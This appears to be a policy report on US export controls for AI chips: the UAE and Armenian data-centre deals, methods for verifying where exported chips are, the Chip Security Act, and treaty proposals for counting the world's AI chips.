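In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt data centre campus in the Emirates. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such project outside the United States. The first part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati AI company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Nvidia agreed to supply its GB300 systems, and the partners expected to switch on the first 200 megawatts in 2026, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), on Mohamed bin Zayed's website. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* explains that the Emirates promised in return to match its purchases with investment in American AI infrastructure.

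G42 announced its first American approval under this agreement in November 2025. The approval allowed it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). At about two and a half H100e each, that is roughly 88,000 H100e, or 11 times what Shreya sent to Russia.

The approval sets a maximum and does not show how many chips arrived. The power supply gives a rough idea of how many the first phase could hold. A new data centre in Armenia has 15 megawatts for 6,144 Nvidia B200s, or about 2.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling. At that rate, the first phase's 200 megawatts could run about 82,000 chips. GB300s draw more power than B200s, but 35,000 of them would probably still need only about half the supply. To fill the site, G42 would need further approvals, or its American partners would have to bring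 their own chips.

Reports on progress differ. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* described the 200 megawatts as almost finished in October 2026. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, published the same month, said it was unclear how far the work had progressed and that everything after Stargate's first gigawatt was still only planned.

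The rest may never be built as one campus. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026, and in April an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target. In September six people told Reuters that the government was quietly changing the plan (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). The National describes the new version as a network of smaller sites, some underground.

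This would protect the hardware but make it harder to monitor. Officials can count the servers on one campus in a single trip, but they would have to visit a dozen buried halls separately, and satellite images would show little of them. An operator can also claim that missing chips burned in a strike. UN inspectors could never fully check Iraq's similar claim that it had destroyed missiles in 1991.

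### The rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS gave some buyers in the Emirates a standing approval, so they no longer need a licence for their purchases. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), advanced chips can go without a licence to:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
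- G42 and its subsidiary Core42
- eight American companies, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, and their subsidiaries

Everyone else in the country still needs a licence. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) stress in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that exporters must check that every end user is on the list, not just the purchaser. G42 therefore can't legally buy hardware on behalf of an unlisted company. A company that only rented G42's machines probably did not count as an end user, but since November 2026 the remote-access rule has applied to Emirati data centres too.

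The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If the two have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply again. BIS did not define the term, but political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM that it could mean moving their headquarters, accepting an American parent company or changing their shareholders.

Ownership could affect enforcement. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS can fine a foreign reseller on its own authority, but the Justice Department needs extradition to put the reseller's staff on trial. American officials may also need a formal agreement with the foreign company's government to trace chips through its records. An American parent would bring at least some of the records and managers within reach of American courts.

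The rule also leaves BIS with less information. BIS expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year across all kinds of goods. Officials learn about a sale from an application while they can still refuse it. Without one, they can still consult the export filing, which records each shipment. But Avellar and Grunewald note that licences and filings only show how much has been shipped over time, so a data centre could lose chips without any change in these records. The rule does not require regular inventory reports from G42, though the two governments may have agreed on some privately. BIS does keep an export control officer in the Emirates.

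### Validated end users

BIS has a more demanding system for data centres that want to buy chips regularly, the "validated end user" programme, which it opened to them in September 2024. An operator applies before it buys, and officials from several US departments examine its customers, security and supply chain. Once approved, it can import chips without a separate licence for each shipment, but must allow on-site reviews. According to Avellar and Grunewald, it must also keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year.

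The logs give inspectors a list of the chips they should expect to find, which BIS lacked in 2023. An inspector with a current log can pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those machines. But the operator writes the log, so the inspector also needs the manufacturer's sales records to notice chips the operator left out.

Avellar and Grunewald described these duties as current in September 2026, which suggests that the status is still in force. Its exact form is less certain, because BIS split it into two new types in January 2025 as part of a worldwide rule on AI chips, then announced that May that it was rescinding the whole rule. This does not affect G42, whose approval comes from the separate Emirati list.

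### G42's assurance framework

G42 has promised some of the same checks voluntarily. On 23 February 2026 (date inferred from The National, 2026), it announced its "intent to develop and implement" a framework for securing American chips. The chips would run in G42's Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security controls it developed with both governments. Under these controls, G42 screens staff, restricts access, keeps regulated work separate and logs activity.

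The new framework would add a continuous record of where each chip is, who controls it and what it is authorised to do. G42 would share information with regulators through set channels. It also plans to use cryptography to track how much computing its clusters do, down to the level of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. G42 did not explain in its announcement how this would work, or how an outsider could check that the logs were complete.

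If the system works, officials could learn about a missing server before the next inspection. But G42 would be checking itself, whereas UN inspectors controlled their own cameras in Iraq. The framework would offer little protection against dummy servers like those in the alleged Super Micro scheme unless regulators could test the machines themselves.

After American and Emirati officials discussed the framework in April 2026, UAE Preferred's *US-UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens 'Ironclad' Partnership* (2026) described it as a "gold-standard" system with safeguards built into the hardware's architecture. G42 had announced only its intention two months earlier, so a report of a friendly meeting is not enough evidence for that description.

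### Firebird in Armenia

Firebird, an American startup with offices in San Francisco and Yerevan, announced a data centre in Armenia in June 2025. On 8 August the American and Armenian governments signed a memorandum on AI and semiconductors, according to ARKA Telecom's *Firebird secures US government license to import NVIDIA chips to Armenia*. That month, Armenia and Azerbaijan also signed a provisional peace deal brokered by President Trump.

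Nikol Pashinyan, the Armenian prime minister, then asked Trump to help speed up the chip licence. He presented the request as part of the peace deal, according to The Armenian Mirror-Spectator's *Nvidia Chip Transfer Approved, Major AI Project 'Confidently' Moving Forward* (2025). Firebird announced in a press release on 20 November that it had received the licence and would invest an initial $500 million (Firebird, 2025). If Pashinyan's account is right, the peace settlement helped the losing side obtain AI chips, whereas the settlement after the First World War took military technology away from the losing side.

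A second licence followed in February 2026. It covered 41,000 GB300s, according to bne IntelliNews' *US firm Firebird to expand AI supercomputing hub in Armenia* (2026), so it was larger than G42's approval of the previous November. Firebird and the US government announced it during Vice President JD Vance's visit to Yerevan.

The first site opened in the town of Hrazdan in summer 2026. The Next Web's *Armenia just opened the region's biggest AI factory* gives the site's specification as 6,144 B200 chips, about one-seventh of the number in the second licence alone. Firebird wants more than 70,000 chips and 300 megawatts by the end of 2027, which would require a 20-fold increase in its power supply in about 17 months.

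| | Chips | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| G42's approval, November 2025 | up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent | 88,000 |
| Firebird's second licence, February 2026 | 41,000 GB300s | 100,000 |
| Firebird's Hrazdan site, summer 2026 | 6,144 B200s | 15,000 |
| Shreya's servers for Russia, 2024 | about 8,000 H100s | 8,000 |

Little is public about the licence terms because BIS does not publish individual licences. Firebird's chief executive, Razmig Hovaghimian, called the rules "very strict, in terms of the physical security, the cybersecurity", according to Zartonk Media (2025). He gave no details about inspections or reports. OC Media, citing Bloomberg, reports that Firebird will sell 80 per cent of the computing capacity to American firms and keep 20 per cent for Armenian ones. If that split applied to the Hrazdan site, Armenian companies would get about 3,000 H100e. The first named customer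 is Perplexity, an American AI search company.

American customers may make the site less useful to Armenia's own government in normal times, but they do not reduce the risk that someone will remove the hardware. Armenia joined a customs union with Russia in 2015, so a smuggler there might face fewer border checks on the way to Russia than one in Abu Dhabi. The site has been open for only a few months, too short a time to judge how well its controls work.

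### Visibility, dependence and leverage

Supporters argue that licensed sales keep chips in known places and tie the buyer to the United States. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, called G42 a critical partner at a Davos event that G42 (2026) publicised. In *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality*, the Emirati commercial attaché, Almheiri (2026), wrote that her country's AI institutions and infrastructure "are built around this partnership". Both had reasons to promote the deal, but EnterpriseAM offers independent support for the claim of dependence. It points out that nearly all the licensed access depends on Nvidia, and that buyers need the same American approvals for rival chips from AMD and Qualcomm. Because chips improve quickly, a buyer that lost its supply would soon fall behind.

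Some evidence suggests that licensing also discourages diversion. The two largest cases that Epoch AI documented, Super Micro and Megaspeed, both ran through Southeast Asia. BIS already required licences for chip exports to the Emirates, but not to Malaysia, where Megaspeed has its data centres. Smugglers may simply have preferred the easier route. The comparison also can't show how well controls in the Emirates would work with far more chips in the country, and BIS acknowledges that smuggling networks could try to exploit the Emirates' busy ports and airports.

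The risk of smuggling also depends on the type of hardware. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that individual H100s and H200s are small enough to smuggle. Nvidia usually sells GB300s in liquid-cooled racks of 72, which are much harder to move unnoticed. A smuggler would need help from the people running the site, so staff screening and surprise inspections would be more useful there than extra border checks.

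Brookings is more concerned about what the host government could do with a data centre that stays where it is. Local law might force an operator to hand over data or change how it runs the site, and spies or insiders might steal a model. If American companies came to rely on computing power in the Gulf, the host could also use that reliance as leverage in a dispute. Brookings plans to study these risks but has not documented any such incidents. The physical danger is already clear from the damage to Amazon's sites.

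Emirati investment may also make the United States less willing to cut off chip supplies. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Another Abu Dhabi company bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, for $500 million. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether that purchase influenced the chip approvals. The payment is grounds for them to investigate, but it is not proof that any decision changed as a result.

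Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, expects the partnership to survive changes in Congress because he sees "a genuine lock-in effect" between American cloud companies and the Gulf. If he is right, the Emirates has less reason to fear a cut-off, because it would hurt American companies too.

G42 has until 6 April 2027 to become an American company. If it misses that deadline and BIS extends its approval anyway, critics will have good reason to think the terms are negotiable. If BIS lets the approval lapse, G42 will need permission for its next chips but will still have those already installed.

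## Proposals for checking where exported chips are

G42 has promised to keep track of its chips, but American officials still have few ways to find out whether exported chips have stayed where they were sent. In August 2026 Avellar and Grunewald set out ten ways to check on exported chips and their buyers that they think the United States could start using within about a year. Some are ordinary office work, such as comparing shipping papers, while one requires the chip itself to respond to a test.

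BIS could check where the chips are itself, require exporters to check as a condition of their licences, or approve independent auditors, though no approval scheme for auditors exists yet. Avellar and Grunewald rate each method by how well it would catch state-backed buyers, companies that buy through shell firms, and brokers set up to resell chips. All of these would find a method rated "high" hard to evade. A sophisticated cheat could evade a "medium" one, and a moderately well-funded cheat could evade a "low" one. The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgement, and nobody has tested them.

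| Method | Who would do it | Rating | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | BIS, exporter or auditor | Low | Forged papers, resale abroad |
| On-site inspection | BIS or auditor | High | A staged site |
| Video inspection | BIS or auditor | Medium | Staged or synthetic pictures |
| Random return requests | BIS or auditor picks, owner ships | High | Another chip with a false label |
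| Location verification | Chipmaker, with exporters or users | High | A hijacked test server, a copied key |
| Customer checks | Exporter or auditor | Medium | Concealed ownership |
| Checks of declared use | Mainly auditors | Low | A front company with a plausible business |

### Papers and customers

A checker traces documents by picking exported chips at random and following each one's records from the factory to the data centre. The contract, shipping papers and warehouse receipt should agree on the quantity and the recipient. Software could do much of this comparison cheaply.

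The paper trail often ends when someone resells the chips. Nvidia sells partly through server makers and a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Under American law, Nvidia is not responsible for what a reseller does unless it knows that the reseller plans to divert the chips. A company cannot avoid responsibility by ignoring warning signs or telling its sales staff not to ask questions. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use document tracing mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to banned customers. It would not stop a careful forger, because forged documents can be consistent with one another.

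Customer checks happen before the sale. The exporter collects the names of the buyer's owners and managers, its addresses and its plans for the chips, then compares this information with American blacklists. For high-risk orders, Avellar and Grunewald propose adding commercial software that searches company filings for concealed links. WireScreen, which found the Russian-language advertisements for B300 servers, sells such a service. But these searches can only find what is in the database, which will have little on a newly registered company. Customer checks also can't show what the buyer does after the sale.

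An auditor could confirm that the exporter did these checks. The exporter has a reason not to report its most doubtful customers, so BIS would compare shipment records with the reports and ask about any large buyer missing from the reports.

Comparing a customer's declared use with its normal business takes little effort, and it would have flagged Shreya, the Indian drugmaker that exported $300 million worth of servers. It works less well against a front company set up with a business that fits the declared use.

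For rented chips, Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing each customer receives. The auditor would multiply the chips' rated speed by the share of it in use, the number of chips and the time in seconds. For example, 760 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed for 90 days would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly the capacity that the rule of November 2026 lets a data centre give Chinese customers without a licence. At that pace, a large 2024 training run of 4 × 10²⁵ operations would take more than four years. A customer that rented the same amount from each of ten providers could in principle finish in about five months. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want cloud companies to share information about suspicious customers, as banks do to detect fraud.

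### Visits and cameras

Before an on-site inspection, the data centre would send its inventory, a floor plan and the names of the staff who will be present. The inspector would then pick serial numbers at random, find those chips and photograph them. BIS usually has no current inventory of its own to check against unless the buyer is a validated end user. Even without one, an inspector can detect a crude fraud, such as 10,000 chips supposedly sent to a building that has room for only 1,000.

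Visits take more staff time and travel than any other method, although Avellar and Grunewald do not estimate their cost. They would reserve visits for high-risk buyers and for cases where another check has found a problem. A visit can fail when the host controls what the inspector sees, as allegedly happened in the Super Micro case, when one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors should therefore compare the staff they meet with the list they received, check labels for signs of tampering, and test whether the machines work.

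Inspecting chips by video is cheaper than inspecting them in person because nobody has to travel. In one version, the data centre would install fixed cameras, each within view of another so that nobody could block one without being filmed. The cameras would sign their footage with a digital certificate stored in the hardware. The IAEA uses purpose-built tamper-resistant cameras, but they are not sold commercially. In the other version, an employee would carry a camera through the building while an auditor gave instructions, such as to open a certain rack or hold up a code. Unpredictable instructions make it harder to play an old recording or generate fake footage. But even if the video is live and genuine, it could show the wrong server with a convincing label.

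### Calling chips back at random

BIS could instead have chips sent to its inspectors. It would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would examine them and send them back. To know whom to ask, BIS would need a chip registry, a record of each chip's serial number, owner and location.

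CNAS estimated in 2023 that a similar plan would cost about $11 million a year, nearly all of it for staff, including one person in each of 30 trade offices. Because most of the costs are fixed, the cost per check would fall from about $22,000 at 500 checks a year to about $2,400 at 5,000.

The checks would cause little disruption. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of the chips a year because of faults. That is about nine in every 2,000, whereas the CNAS plan would call in one in every 2,000. BIS could also lend the owner a spare. The method suits chips that technicians can remove individually, but it would be more awkward for rack-sized systems such as the GB300.

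The deadline is meant to prove that the chip was already in the country, but in 48 hours a smuggler could bring one back from Hong Kong and hand it to a courier in Singapore. The flight takes about four hours, and a chip fits in a suitcase. Avellar and Grunewald would require an established courier, which would make it harder to send the chip directly from China but would not stop a smuggler from carrying it to Singapore first. Their "high" rating seems generous unless the deadline is much shorter.

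### How many checks are enough?

A small number of random checks can detect large losses. If 10 per cent of a large stock of chips is missing, each check has a 90 per cent chance of picking a chip that is still there. The chance that 29 checks all do so is 0.9²⁹, or just under 5 per cent, so 29 checks have about a 95 per cent probability of finding at least one missing chip. If only 1 per cent of the chips are missing, about 299 checks are needed for the same probability.

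CNAS uses the general formula *n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *m*), where *n* is the number of checks, *p* the desired probability of finding that chips are missing and *m* the share of chips missing. CNAS wanted a 90 per cent chance of noticing within six months that 10,000 chips were missing from a stock of a million, which takes 229 checks, or about 460 a year. In a stock of ten million, 10,000 chips would be 0.1 per cent, and BIS would need about ten times as many checks.

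The sample has to come from the whole stock. An inspector who does all 29 checks in one data centre with an honest operator learns nothing about the others. Even if 29 checks across the whole stock find no gap, the chance that many chips are missing also depends on how likely that was before the checks, so the result does not make it 95 per cent certain that less than a tenth are missing.

The formula assumes that an inspector who looks for a missing chip will notice that it is gone. Substituted serial numbers break this assumption, because the inspector finds the right number on the wrong chip. If inspectors recognise only half of the substitutes, a 10 per cent loss is as hard to find as a 5 per cent loss would be with honest labels. The table shows how many checks would then give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap:

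| Substitutes that inspectors recognise | 10% of chips missing | 1% of chips missing |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29 | 299 |
| Half | 59 | 598 |
| One in ten | 299 | 2,995 |
| None | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Return requests have the same weakness, because an owner who could convincingly relabel chips would need only a few spares to answer one request after another, even if thousands of the registered chips were in China.

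Chips can also be missing for innocent reasons. If owners replaced 0.45 per cent of their chips in a year and nobody updated the registry, 299 checks would have about a three-in-four chance of including at least one discarded chip. A missing chip is therefore a reason to ask questions, and only a pattern of missing chips would point to smuggling.

### Timing a chip's answer

Location verification checks where a chip is by timing its reply to a message, rather than by relying on labels. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends a random number to the chip over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature to confirm that the right chip replied, and measures how long the reply took.

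Light in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark server gets a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a request, the signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip between them takes at least 26 milliseconds. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore therefore rules out Hong Kong and all of mainland China.

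Chips close to the Chinese border are harder to check. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from China, and a signal can make the round trip in 1.5 milliseconds. Vietnam would need its own landmarks, and the chip would have to sign its answer very quickly, because signing time counts towards the measured round-trip time. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best. The method can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres or show who is using the chip.

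A slow reply does not prove that a chip is far away. The signal may have taken an indirect route or waited behind other traffic, or the owner may have delayed it on purpose. Even a chip in the next building could take 40 milliseconds to reply.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could also use fast private cables to make a chip look closer than it is. This would work if the system converts time into distance based on ordinary internet traffic, which rarely takes the shortest route, but not if it assumes the fastest speed physically possible. Even in empty space, light covers only 1,500 kilometres in 5 milliseconds, well short of the distance from Singapore to Hong Kong.

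Other attacks are harder to rule out. Someone who took over a landmark could make it report false times. If a smuggler copied a chip's secret key, a machine in Singapore could respond in place of a chip in China. One proposed defense is to register each chip at a specific address and place many landmarks near countries with a high risk of diversion, so that anyone cheating would have to fool several landmarks at once.

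Chips also cannot respond to location checks while they are in transit or in a warehouse. If someone diverted a shipment, BIS would notice only when the chips failed to report by a deadline, and the buyer could blame construction delays or a missing power line. BIS would still learn of a problem sooner than in the Super Micro case, where it inspected more than two years after the alleged scheme began.

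The estimated cost is low, at less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. So far, a rudimentary prototype has worked on Nvidia's H100. This suggests that the idea works when the chip's owner cooperates, but it is weak evidence that it would work against a well-funded owner who wants to cheat.

### Nvidia's own software

In 2025 Nvidia introduced optional monitoring software, later called Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a small program on its servers, which sends data about the chips to a website that Nvidia runs. Nvidia says the full release covers inventory, health checks and attestation (signed proof of a chip's identity). Operators can use it to look for overheating or faulty chips and to track where their chips are. *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, in Tom's Hardware,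 pointed out that voluntary software may do little against smugglers, who have a strong incentive not to install it.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips. Reuters' *Nvidia to deploy tracking tech, appoint security executives to tighten chip oversight* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 processors and lets customers verify their identity and location for BIS audits. No outsider has checked that number, which is smaller than the 136,000 processors that Megaspeed alone imported.

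Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia did not give a start date, list the chips covered or explain what would happen to customers that refuse. The attestation reportedly works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which would leave out the H100 and H200. The requirement would apply to a company like Megaspeed, which rents out its servers, but it might not have applied to Company-1 in the Super Micro case, because Company-1 ordered servers as if for its own use.

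Nvidia made the announcement three days before a Senate hearing on its compliance with export controls. Jensen Huang, who had returned as chief executive 11 days after resigning, was the witness. The hearing gave Nvidia a reason to show that it was acting, but a compulsory system would still be a real change if the company refused to sell to customers that did not use it.

### The Chip Security Act

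Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such checks by law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026 by 42 votes to none, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The vote only sent the bill to the full House, although some reports said Congress had passed it.

Accounts of the bill differ on whether it requires location verification. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a press release from the House committee on China, says it does. ZDNet Korea says the bill does not make location tracking or a remote off switch compulsory. The text that the committee approved supports ZDNet Korea's account. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its definition of a "chip security mechanism", which can be software,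 hardware or a physical measure, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. The Commerce Department would choose among about four options, one of which is location verification. Avellar and Grunewald quote stronger wording that refers directly to location verification, probably from an earlier version of the bill.

Within a year of the bill becoming law, the department would have to require a mechanism that reliably shows whether an exported chip has gone to a forbidden destination. This duty would apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, and the department would study further safeguards. The department could waive some rules if they harmed American competitiveness.

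Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a company could prepare for them. The alleged use of dummy servers in the Super Micro case makes this a serious concern. If the department chose scheduled visits, companies could comply with the law without giving officials much better information than they have now. Rehman also thinks a year is too long to wait, although a year is the maximum.

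By early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to passing. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with one bill on chip sales to China and another on chipmaking machines. She does not name her sources, but Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a report that Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had backed the measures, which was the last approval needed to include them. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but neither chamber had yet voted on the final package.

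### Would it work, and would it scare off buyers?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it. Nvidia's announcement that it would require its own software also undermines the claim that tracking may be infeasible. "Untested" is fairer, because nobody has shown that the software works when a chip's owner tries to falsify its location.

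Nvidia objects on security grounds that hackers can use any secret way into a chip. In August 2025 it said its chips should not have "kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). This is a strong argument against a remote off switch, which could let an attacker shut down thousands of servers at once. It applies much less to location verification, where the chip only has to sign a number. Any new software can still contain flaws, so the proposed design limits how much of the chip can be accessed by the part that answers the landmark. Nvidia also planned to publish the code of the program that customers install, so they can check what it does.

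The privacy risk depends on the design. A landmark needs only the chip's identity and the time it took to reply. Fleet Intelligence collects more, including how hard the chips are working and how much power they use, and Nvidia could learn a good deal about a customer's business from this data. Nvidia has not made clear whether BIS would see the data outside audits. A foreign government might accept a location test but object to an American company monitoring how its data centres run.

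Chinese officials have already warned Nvidia against adding tracking features, according to Vietnam Star. Tracking might also drive away other buyers. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, compares the bill with a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American controls. He fears that chip buyers will go to Huawei. He says the company shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

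The satellite case shows that buyers can leave when export rules become too burdensome. But the Huawei figure covers sales in China, where both the American and Chinese governments restrict Nvidia, so it is weak evidence of what a buyer in Malaysia or Brazil would do. Huawei admits that it cannot make enough chips to meet demand, so for now most foreign buyers would struggle to replace Nvidia. That could change in a few years if Chinese production grows as planned.

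Three security companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, argue that reliable checks would increase sales by letting officials approve exports faster. They acknowledge that they would benefit because they develop this kind of technology, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). Their argument is plausible for honest buyers in countries that BIS considers risky. Under the rule of November 2026, these buyers often need a licence, and proof that their earlier chips are still in place could help them get one. But the bill does not promise them faster treatment in return.

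### How much BIS can do itself

CNAS says BIS made roughly 1,000 end-use checks in 2021, about a tenth of them before granting a licence, to see whether the buyer was genuine, and the rest after the goods had shipped. Those roughly 900 later checks had to cover everything from machine tools to chips. The CNAS sampling plan alone would need about 500 chip checks a year for a stock of a million exported chips and 5,000 for a stock of ten million.

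The bureau's export control officers abroad, such as the one in the Emirates, could not do that many extra checks alone, so CNAS's plan would add staff at the 30 trade offices. It also suggests that the United States help nine governments, including those of India, Malaysia, Singapore and the Emirates, to run their own checks. This would spread the work but rely partly on governments that earn money from the trade. Malaysia, for example, hosts many of the data centres that its officials would have to inspect.

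The Trump administration has asked Congress to give BIS $450 million for the 2027 financial year, more than twice the bureau's budget in mid-2025. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not be enough, partly because the bureau's technology is out of date. BIS also has to handle the extra licence applications that the November 2026 rule creates.

The preferred methods therefore put most of the work on private companies. Chipmakers would run the landmark servers, and exporters or approved auditors would screen customers and read documents. BIS would run an online system that compares the companies' reports with its shipment records, and its officers would investigate the cases that don't match. But exporters profit from the sales they would be checking. Auditors might be more independent, but if the exporter chose and paid them, they could lose business by finding too many problems. BIS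 could reduce that risk by assigning the auditors itself and rechecking a random sample of their work.

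## Proposals for counting all AI chips and finding hidden data centres

If the Chip Security Act becomes law, American officials will learn more about the chips that American companies export, but not about those that Huawei makes in China. The Act also won't give Chinese officials any information about American data centres. Two rivals that agreed to limit AI would each want a count of all the AI chips the other owned, including those it had before the agreement. No states have agreed to such a count, but several groups of researchers have worked out what it would involve.

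Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the full text of a possible treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose researchers fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, would wipe out humanity. Their treaty would stop most frontier AI development, under a council led by the United States and China. They admit that the political will for this does not exist. But a milder agreement, such as a cap on each side's total computing power, would need much the same count of AI chips.

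### The opening declaration

The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a fortieth of what a large model might have taken to train in 2024. Officials would monitor any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the draft's calculation, 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations at half their rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic.

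Each state would have 120 days to find all such clusters on its territory, bring them into declared sites and submit a register. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely. The register would list the location, type, number and network connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available. The state would have to update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead, so that inspectors could watch.

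A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had overseen and certified its destruction. This rule would help avoid disputes like the one over the missiles that Iraq said it had destroyed.

Inspectors could use these records to keep a running total. In a hypothetical example, a state declares 2 million chips, receives 300,000 new ones over the next year and destroys 40,000, so inspectors should find 2.26 million. If they find only 2.25 million, 10,000 chips are missing, enough to perform 10²⁴ operations in just over a day. But if the state had left 50,000 chips out of its opening declaration, the total would still balance, as Iraq's figures for missile engines did.

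*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to keep the chip count accurate over time. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Alternatively, the chips could report their location through timed replies, a method that some American proposals also use. Inspections could start immediately, but most remote methods need years of development and better protection for the chips' secret keys.

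Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into looking for secret data centres. Hidden sites may be hard to find, and a search for big buildings could miss several medium-sized sites that may be able to share the work of one large one, but chips all come from a small number of factories.

### Counting at the factory

Koopmanschap and Barten (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026) point out that if every new chip went straight onto a register, the search for hidden chips would have to succeed only once, at the start of the agreement. They consider this realistic because so few companies could supply a secret buyer. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced dies, three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML makes all extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

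Under the draft agreement, officials would track each chip from the wafer to a declared data centre, and production would stop at any factory they could not monitor. Members could normally sell chips to one another but not to outsiders. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the approval of the whole council, because a state could build up its factories as a member and then leave.

Most of the important chip factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement used for Taiwan's nuclear sites. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

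Monitoring factories also has a precedent. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could stay at the gates of certain missile plants for 13 years, where they weighed and sometimes X-rayed vehicles large enough to carry a missile. A chip fits in a pocket, so the same checks at the gates of a chip factory would achieve little, and inspectors would have to count the chips inside the factory.

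That count depends on the factory's yield. In the earlier example of Huawei's Ascend 950, a yield of 50 per cent gave 3.4 million finished chips a year. If the factory told inspectors that its yield was 45 per cent, it could keep about 340,000 chips a year off the register. Inspectors would need to count the rejected dies as well as the good ones, or test a sample of them. The draft also calls for monitoring memory production and packaging. This provides a second check, because a factory with secret dies would need memory for them too.

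China is the hardest case for this approach because foreign inspectors have no access to its growing chip industry. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that factories for frontier chips are too large and complex for anyone to build in secret today. Even if they are right, a state can misreport the output of a known factory.

### Twenty million chips

Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to estimate how much of the world's stock outsiders can already account for:

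| | AI chips |
|---|---|
| World total | 20.2 million |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million |
| Remainder | 4.5 million |
| of which attributed to China | 1.12 million |
| of which smaller known companies and unknown owners | 3.36 million |

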